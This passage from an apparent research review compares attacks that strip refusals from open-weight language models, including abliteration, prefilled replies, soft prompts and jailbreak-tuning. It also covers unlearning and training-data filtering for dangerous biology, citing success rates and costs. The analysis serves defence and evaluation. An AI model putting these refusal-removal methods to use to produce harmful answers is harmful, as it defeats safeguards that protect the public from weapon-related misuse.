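Fine-tuning isn't part of the composite, but the researchers tested it on Llama 3.2 1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. None of the seven defences differed from the undefended model by more than 0.07. INSEP had therefore left the model's ability to give harmful answers intact, and an attacker who changed the weights could quickly get the model to give them again.

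### Does intact knowledge guarantee a successful attack?

Kuo and colleagues base their case for removing the knowledge on experiments, not a proof, so they leave open whether some future form of refusal training could succeed.

Refusal training should be judged by whether an attacker who doesn't already have the answer can find a change that makes the model provide it. We learn little about refusal from the mere existence of a successful attack, since the soft prompt experiments showed that an attacker can make a model output almost any text by supplying the answer themselves.

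An attacker with full control of a model can't necessarily extract everything it knows, just as someone who has an encrypted file can't necessarily read it. In principle, a developer could encrypt the dangerous knowledge in a model, but then nobody without the key could use that knowledge for any purpose. For the public, the result would be much the same as removing it.

Refusal training has the more difficult aim of getting a model to use its knowledge of, say, chemistry to answer a student's question but withhold it from someone making a weapon. To answer the student, the model needs a mechanism for turning that knowledge into output. An attacker needs to make a harmful request activate that mechanism, for instance by making the later layers process the request as harmless. This is a good reason to expect that attacks will usually exist when harmful and harmless uses overlap. The reason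 is weaker for knowledge with only harmful uses, because the model never needs such a mechanism for it.

The argument doesn't establish how hard the route is to find, even where it exists. A defence might entangle refusal with the model's other abilities so thoroughly that removing refusal badly damages them. INSEP is a small step towards this, since deleting the direction that the attacker estimates no longer removes refusal. But fine-tuning still defeats it, so a fairly short search over the weights can separate refusal from ability, at least in one small model. We don't know whether an equally short search over inputs or activations would succeed.

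#### What a higher cost would achieve

A defence could also be useful without making attacks impossible, if it made them expensive enough. Suppose that finding an attack costs $F$ dollars, that people then use it successfully $n$ times, and that each attempt costs $v$ dollars and has a probability $p$ of succeeding. The average cost of a harmful answer is

$$\frac{F}{n} + \frac{v}{p}.$$

Forcing attackers to start again for each request would protect a popular model much better than making the first attack difficult. A direction that costs \$10,000 to find adds only \$10 to the cost of each answer after 1,000 successful uses, and far less if its discoverer publishes it. If each request instead needs its own search, with attempts that cost 10 cents and succeed 1% of the time, each answer costs \$10 on average, however many people use the method.

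Existing defences haven't made refusal survive white-box access. The five abliteration settings that defeated SEAM worked on most new requests, and in the 2024 study of soft prompts, one set of vectors worked on over 96% of unseen requests to each of the circuit-breaker models. Most of the work in both attacks is done only once, and one skilled person can do it for everyone else.

INSEP made the attacks in its tests less successful, but Brugere and colleagues don't measure the cost of finding a new attack, which could be a few dollars or many thousands. The cost of attacking a given model is also likely to fall over time, because the released weights stay the same while attackers develop and share better methods.

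## Removing the knowledge instead of training refusal

However an attacker manipulates a model, the reply depends only on the weights, what the attacker supplies and the random numbers used in sampling. Let $W$ be the weights, $R$ the reply and $K$ a fact that the attacker wants to learn. If nothing the attacker supplies contains information about $K$ beyond what they got from the model, then

$$I(K;R) \le I(K;W),$$

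where $I$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The reply can't reveal more about the fact than the weights do.

Suppose the fact is a four-digit code, and all 10,000 possibilities are equally likely. If the training data had no connection to the code, no prefill, soft prompt or steering vector can raise a reply's chance of being right above 1 in 10,000. If the data contained clues that narrow the code down to 20 possibilities, a capable model might work out those 20 and be right one time in 20. The attacker could collect all 20 candidates but would still need a way to recognise the right one.

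Trained refusal has to withstand every possible manipulation, but a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it under any of them, including attacks not yet invented. The attacker then has to supply the knowledge, by fine-tuning or in the prompt. This protection depends on the knowledge being missing and not just hard to reach, and unlearning a subject after training and filtering it out of the training data differ in this respect.

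### Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place

A simple form of unlearning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

Each $L$ is high when the model predicts a set of texts badly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to forgetting. Training should therefore make the model worse at predicting the unwanted texts while keeping it good at predicting the rest. But the model can get worse at the unwanted texts either by losing the facts or by learning not to output them, and both score equally well under the formula.

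The Harry Potter experiment by Schwinn and colleagues was an early sign of this problem. With one reply per question, the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the 55 questions correctly, and the version trained to forget the books answered 3.6%. The best soft prompt attack raised this to 30.9%, but it had many tries, so its score is not directly comparable with the other two. Combining soft prompts with repeated sampling reached 38.2%, which is higher than the original model's single-reply score. Still, information that can be recovered by asking repeatedly has not been safely deleted.

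Che and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget potentially dangerous biology, and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding a model released by other researchers gave them 65. They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input text, and the other six were tampering attacks. Four of those six changed the weights, and two, on the embeddings and the activations, were inference-time attacks.

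The researchers optimised each attack to work on any question, so that it couldn't simply supply the answer to a particular one. They measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, whose questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. To rank the methods, they calculated an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{drop in WMDP}) - (\text{drop in general ability})}{\text{original WMDP} - \text{chance}}.$$

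The table shows the four best methods and TAR, the defence against fine-tuning described earlier. The three middle columns give accuracy on WMDP. RMU pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random vector. The best method, representation rerouting (the technique behind circuit breakers), cut WMDP accuracy from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point. Its score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45$, or about 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

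| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering restored nearly all of the knowledge that representation rerouting appeared to have removed when tested only with text attacks. TAR resisted tampering much better, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

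The high figures for tampering show that the knowledge was still in the model. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little training is very unlikely to have taught the model the subject from scratch. But because fine-tuning was especially effective, the figures probably don't show what an inference-time attacker could achieve.

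#### Using tampering to anticipate other attacks

Che and colleagues also asked whether developers can use tampering to predict how a model will fare against text attacks they haven't seen. They compared two fine-tuning attacks with the five text attacks, none of which they had used in training the models. On 64 of the 65 models, the better fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack. On 60 of the 65, it also did at least as well as an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team.

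Fine-tuning therefore gave a fairly reliable upper estimate, but not a guaranteed one. All 65 models came from the same Llama model, and most were successive versions from eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

Models that were more vulnerable to embedding and activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst text attack's result raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

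### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how the researchers filtered the training data for biology that might help someone make a weapon.

Their filter first looked for blocklisted terms such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed any document containing at least two, which eliminated 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

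Measuring what the models didn't know was difficult because a model can score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

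An attack on the activations worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when they could see all the options, but not when they had to score each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing from the options. If so, it improved their use of clues in the question but couldn't produce knowledge that the weights lacked, as the bound at the start of the section would predict.

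The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. This took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. That text can't have supplied the answers, so circuit breaking must have left them in the weights.

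### Later tests of filtering

Two 2026 studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole medical documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases. At the largest size, the model trained without medical words and phrases predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The model trained without medical documents did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

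The filtered models were also fine-tuned on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Compared with unlearning with RMU, this took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering at the largest model size, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, the approach used in *Deep Ignorance*.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports an even less encouraging result for filtering alone. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel, undid the effect of document filtering by the same measure. Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. This raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, which is 20 times as many but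 still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. The second defence had little effect on general text.

The studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning on medical papers teaches a model their style as well as their content, while the unfiltered model used for comparison had learned mostly from educational web pages. The fine-tuned model could therefore catch up in predicting the papers without learning as much medicine. Small models also know less medicine, so they are easier to match. Tests with factual questions are more relevant to misuse, so I would not treat the novel-length figure as the amount of text needed to restore a dangerous capability.

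None of these models is close to the size of today's leading open-weight models. OpenAI offers some evidence from a larger one, GPT-OSS, although it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved the data from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-OSS with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without that halving. After both models were trained to stop refusing, GPT-OSS did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. Halving the data may be too weak a measure, because if 200 documents explain a fact, 100 of them remain.

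Developers also filter training data for different purposes, so a reader who knows only that a model's data was filtered can infer little about which dangerous subjects were left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excluded data on many viruses. The filters described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cover sexual content and personal data, and Beam's developers leave filters for individual harms to future work.

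### What filtering costs and what it misses

Filtering also removes knowledge that people legitimately need. In both medical studies, the models became slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep. Removing tokens instead of documents reduces this loss, because a page about genetically modified crops can stay in the data without its passage on hepatitis vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could give trusted users a database of the missing material. This doesn't safeguard open-weight models, since anyone who has the material can give it to the model.

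A model might also learn a subject from what the filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. In the four-digit example, a filter has to remove the clues as well as the code. One response is to filter broadly, as the blocklist did. Filtering also worked better on larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is reassuring.

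Retrieval is a more immediate problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They argue that someone who can find the right document with a search tool could read it without the model's help. This is convincing for these questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, but less so for a project that requires combining dozens of technical papers, where a model could save a novice a lot of work.

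Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even when the abstract was in the prompt. But fine-tuning combined with the abstract defeated every version, including those with circuit breaking.

Filtering does little against harms that need no rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust to attack, perhaps because a model must be trained on some toxic text to recognise it. Developers still depend on refusal or on measures outside the model to prevent such harms.

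Filtering can still be compatible with refusal training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Testing a model without its refusals

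Filtering can miss things, so a developer still has to find out what a model can do before releasing it. Refusals can hide those capabilities. GPT-OSS scored zero on an OpenAI test that asks for long answers about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and made it better at biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues call this kind of test malicious fine-tuning. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. To make the model as good as possible at biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols in which another model had inserted errors.

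The resulting model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-OSS did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after this training.

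In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference because the model had never refused the test tasks. Training on 264 hacking challenges helped only slightly, and without hints the model failed every exercise on a simulated network. It failed mostly because it lacked general skills, such as managing its time and sticking with promising approaches. No filter for dangerous facts would affect those skills.

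A test like this also partly covers inference-time attacks. If a model isn't dangerous after its developer has removed its refusals and added expertise, an attacker who only steers it or writes the start of its reply is unlikely to get more out of it. Che and colleagues' results support using fine-tuning as a stand-in for other attacks, though the exceptions they found show that it can miss some.

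But the test can't rule out a better attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools. Most of their tests used harmless tasks in place of steps in a real attack. Better software for running agents might later fix some of the failures in the hacking exercises.

The test also measures marginal risk poorly, because the researchers didn't give competing open-weight models the same training. They therefore underestimated what attackers could already do with those models, and may have overstated how much GPT-OSS added to the risk. And because the test simulates a skilled, well-funded attacker, it doesn't measure how much refusal training reduces misuse by everyone else.

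## Inference-time attacks compared with fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS to estimate the worst it could do. A developer could rely on such a test alone if fine-tuning achieved everything that an inference-time attack can. Fine-tuning has clear advantages for an attacker, but it requires more of them, and the few direct comparisons give mixed results.

### What each attack needs and produces

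The table uses prefills and soft prompts to represent inference-time attacks because a prefill requires very little of the attacker and a soft prompt considerably more. Abliteration falls between inference-time attacks and fine-tuning. Like fine-tuning, it changes the weights and produces a new model file, but it involves no training and has the same effect as removing the refusal direction while the model runs. Kuo and colleagues call it an inference-time attack even though they edit the weights.

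| Criterion | Prefill | Soft prompt | Abliteration | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and gradients | Neither, in Kuo and colleagues | Gradients but no harmful answers, in Schwinn and colleagues | Harmful and harmless prompts but no gradients, in Kuo and colleagues | Gradients and 1,350 examples, in Hossain and colleagues |
| Cost | A new opening for each request, in Struppek and colleagues | Per request, or once for a universal one, in Schwinn and colleagues | Once, for under 5 dollars, in Arditi and colleagues | Once per model, in Hossain and colleagues |
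| What the attacker can share | Text written in advance, in Struppek and colleagues | Vectors that work on new requests to one model, in Schwinn and colleagues | A model file, such as the Gemma 3 in Struppek and colleagues | A model file, such as the "uncensored" Llama 3 in Che and colleagues |
| General ability | Little loss if the model still reasons, in Struppek and colleagues | Fluent replies but no test of ability, in Schwinn and colleagues | MMLU down from 68% to 67%, in Kuo and colleagues | Small losses or severe ones, depending on settings, in Hossain and colleagues |
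| New knowledge | None, in Kuo and colleagues | Only text the attacker already has, in Chen, Xu and colleagues | None, in Kuo and colleagues | Possible with enough text, in Rathi and Radford |

An attacker who only wants to remove refusals needs far fewer than 1,350 examples. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 64 harmful examples, the best StrongREJECT score was about 0.63, and with 3,000 examples it was about 0.7. Training on harmless text also tended to weaken refusals.

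An attacker may accept some loss of general ability because, as Kuo and colleagues point out, they can keep the original model for ordinary questions and send only the harmful ones to the altered copy. The loss then matters only if it makes the harmful answers worse. That could happen with abliteration. Struppek and colleagues found that abliterated models often failed to write usable prefills for mathematics problems, and used GPT-5 Mini for those instead.

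People can share programs that carry out inference-time attacks, just as they can share fine-tuned or abliterated models. But a model file is more convenient because it works in ordinary software. It can also make other attacks easier. In the February 2026 study, the abliterated Gemma 3 generated most of the prefills.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

Hossain and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running nine attacks on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and the ninth was a soft prompt. The study did not include prefills or abliteration.

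For each model and fine-tuning attack, the researchers tried 40 settings. They discarded any that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, then chose the most harmful of the rest. If $H(c)$ is the StrongREJECT score with setting $c$, $U(c)$ the MMLU-Pro score and $U_0$ the original MMLU-Pro score, they chose

$$c^* = \arg\max_c H(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) \ge 0.9\,U_0.$$

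Suppose a model originally scores 40% on MMLU-Pro, which puts the rule's floor at 36%. One setting gives a harm score of 0.90 but lowers MMLU-Pro to 25%, while another gives 0.80 and lowers it only to 38%. Under the rule, the second setting is selected because the first falls below the floor.

The limit greatly affects some results. Without it, the most harmful setting for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by about 41 percentage points. MMLU-Pro is only one test, but when scores on it fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming usually fell by at least 10% too.

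Even with the limit, every model reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most effective. It fine-tunes the model on harmful examples that all contain the same cue or framing, so that the model learns to comply when the cue appears. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the attacks ranked roughly as follows:

1. The three kinds of jailbreak-tuning usually raised harm the most.
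2. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning came next, and doing it in another language worked about as well. Training a small set of added parameters did at least as well as training all the weights in 14 of the 21 models.
3. Soft prompts had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to increase harm.

The third line groups two attacks because the paper's discussion doesn't rank them against each other. Jailbreak-tuning's lead doesn't seem to depend on how much of the training data is harmful. It led in the first version, which used 2% harmful examples for it, and in the version published in August, which used only harmful examples.

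The soft prompt's low ranking is less reliable. The researchers tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack but only one for the soft prompt, which they took from earlier research. They didn't search for better soft prompt settings because each run took about seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. However, they could have tried about five settings with the compute used for 40 fine-tuning runs. The later test of circuit breakers showed that this attack can be very sensitive to its settings, so the comparison probably understates its strength.

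### Are soft prompts cheaper than fine-tuning?

Schwinn and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which attack needs fewer resources in the first version of their paper, from February 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 50 steps and measured an attack success rate of 88.8%. A universal soft prompt reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. It also used less memory and needed no examples of harmful answers.

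This test favoured the soft prompt. The researchers optimised it on 130 requests from the same list as the test requests, but fine-tuned the model on 100 conversations from a different source. They stopped fine-tuning at 50 steps, so there is no fine-tuning result to compare with the soft prompt's 93.6% success rate after 90 steps. They also measured success by checking replies for refusal phrases, which can count a useless reply as a success. However, embedding attacks produced replies with higher toxicity scores than fine-tuning, which is some evidence that the successes were real. The experiment shows that a universal soft prompt can compete with a small fine-tuning run, with apparently untuned settings, on one old model.

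The two findings about cost may still both be right, because a universal soft prompt is a one-off cost and an individual one is not. Let $F$ be the cost of one fine-tuning run and $v$ the cost of optimising a soft prompt for one request. Individual soft prompts are cheaper for anyone with fewer than

$$N = \frac{F}{v}$$

requests. Suppose that Hossain and colleagues optimised a separate soft prompt for each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests. If that cost 7.5 times as much as fine-tuning, then $313v = 7.5F$, and $N$ is about 42. Someone with a dozen requests would spend less on soft prompts, and someone with a thousand would spend less on fine-tuning. An attacker who tried all 40 fine-tuning settings would need about 1,700 requests to recover the extra cost.

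These figures are rough and leave out the attacker's time. They also compare only two attacks, both of which need gradients. A prefill needs no gradients, and abliteration needs only a fairly small number of forward passes to find the refusal direction, so an attacker who wants to save money would probably try one of those first.

### Prefilled replies against abliterated models

Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration on three models. They sent each ClearHarm request five times to abliterated versions of GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next Instruct and Qwen3-Next Thinking, without a prefill. The attack success rates were 98.3%, 91.6% and 78.2%.

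These rates are about the same as prefilling achieved when one success in 115 tries was enough. With five tries, the best prefill strategy did nearly as well as abliteration on Qwen3-Next Instruct and somewhat worse on GPT-OSS-120B. Abliteration did clearly better on Qwen3-Next Thinking, where the best general prefill strategy reached only 32%.

The researchers then compared the quality of the replies. For each request they took the most helpful reply from each method, favouring longer ones, and had GPT-5.2 judge which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, in case the judge favoured whichever reply came first.

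| Model | Method whose replies GPT-5.2 preferred | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prefilling | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | Abliteration | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Abliteration | 92.2% |

The results vary too much for either method to be generally better. A prefill written specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised prefilling's win rate on that model to 28.5%, which suggests that part of the difference comes from the quality of the prefills. The particular abliterated copies may matter too. Abliteration can damage a model, and the researchers say this may have affected the results.

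The comparison used each method's best reply, which probably favoured prefilling because it had as many as 115 tries and the abliterated model had only five. This makes abliteration's wins on the Qwen models more convincing and weakens the evidence from prefilling's win on GPT-OSS. GPT-5.2 also didn't check whether the replies were correct, and a wrong answer can be long and well organised. Its choice of GPT-OSS's prefilled replies therefore doesn't conflict with the large drop in that model's mathematics score when a prefill skips its reasoning. Struppek and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it is hard to conclude more from it than that both methods can produce detailed replies.

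### Does fine-tuning make the other attacks redundant?

There is a fairly strong case that hardening a released model against prefills would achieve little if fine-tuning will remove its refusals anyway, as it did for all 21 models above. Fine-tuning can change any weight, so in principle it can reproduce an abliterated model exactly, and it can teach a model to open its replies the way a prefill would. It can also add knowledge, which matters if the developer filtered the training data. The changes last, and one person can fine-tune a model and share it with everyone else.

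Kuo and colleagues accept that fine-tuning is "the most expressive class of attacks". Their objection is that defences against it fail under simpler attacks, as TAR and SEAM did under abliteration. The two claims are consistent because an attack can be capable of more in principle and still find less in practice. Let $H(\theta)$ be the harm that a model with weights $\theta$ can do, and let $\theta_{\text{abl}}$ be the weights after abliteration. Then

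$$\max_\theta H(\theta) \ge H(\theta_{\text{abl}}),$$

since the abliterated weights are one of the possible choices of $\theta$. But an evaluator doesn't measure the left side. They measure $H(\theta_{\text{ft}})$, where $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is whatever a particular training run ended up with, and this can be lower than $H(\theta_{\text{abl}})$.

Defences against fine-tuning, such as SEAM, are designed to make it hard for training to find weights that let the model answer harmful requests competently. Such weights may still exist close to the defended model's own, and abliteration can reach them because it calculates its edit directly from the activations.

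In tests by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration beat fine-tuning on the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, and also on a version defended with RepNoise, by 87.0% to 75.8%. This doesn't establish that abliteration is the stronger attack, because it had many tries per request, while fine-tuning used a single recipe with mostly harmless examples. An attacker free to choose the data would be unlikely to choose that mixture.

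Fine-tuning makes inference-time attacks redundant against a model with no special defences, at least for an attacker who has the hardware and knows how to use it. They are less clearly redundant for an attacker who lacks the hardware or the skill, or for a customer of a hosting company that accepts prefills but doesn't offer fine-tuning. If a developer has hardened a model against fine-tuning, these simpler attacks may be the best ones available.

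### What an evaluator misses by testing one route

An evaluator who tests only fine-tuning can conclude that a defence protects the model when it only obstructs training. They would also miss weaknesses in how the model runs, such as GPT-OSS's dependence on its reasoning stage. Fine-tuning and inference-time attacks also partly overlap. Hossain and colleagues varied the chat template along with the training settings because earlier work had found that the template can make a real difference to whether fine-tuning succeeds.

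Attacks can also work better together. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, Kuo and colleagues got a success rate of 41% with abliteration, 20% with a simple prefill and 80% with both. If the two attacks had worked independently, at least one of them would have succeeded on

$$1 - (1 - 0.41)(1 - 0.20) \approx 53\%$$

of requests, so the combination reached many requests that probably neither attack could have reached alone. The benefit isn't universal. On the 8-billion-parameter version, adding the prefill made no difference on one list of requests and lowered the success rate on two others.

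The opposite mistake is to test only inference-time attacks. ART and INSEP both made abliteration less effective but left models about as vulnerable to fine-tuning as before, so an evaluator who tested only abliteration would have seen just the improvement. Testing abliteration alone also doesn't show how easily an attacker could teach a model a subject that its developer had filtered out of the training data, which is the main question about a filtered model.

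Che and colleagues tested 11 attacks on unlearned models and analysed the results with principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying patterns in many measurements. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. A model that was weak against one attack was therefore often weak against similar ones, and an evaluator could learn much of what all 11 attacks showed from a few well-chosen ones. But the most important pattern separated the two attacks that fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the other nine, which included soft prompts and changes to the activations, so an evaluator should include at least one attack from each group. The experiment concerned unlearning, and the patterns for refusal could be different.

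Hossain and colleagues ran a large study, but none of their nine attacks tried to remove the refusal direction, which is the attack ReFAT is meant to withstand. After the malicious attacks they did run, the model hardened with ReFAT refused about as rarely as the undefended one. This result doesn't show whether ReFAT works against the attack it was designed for.
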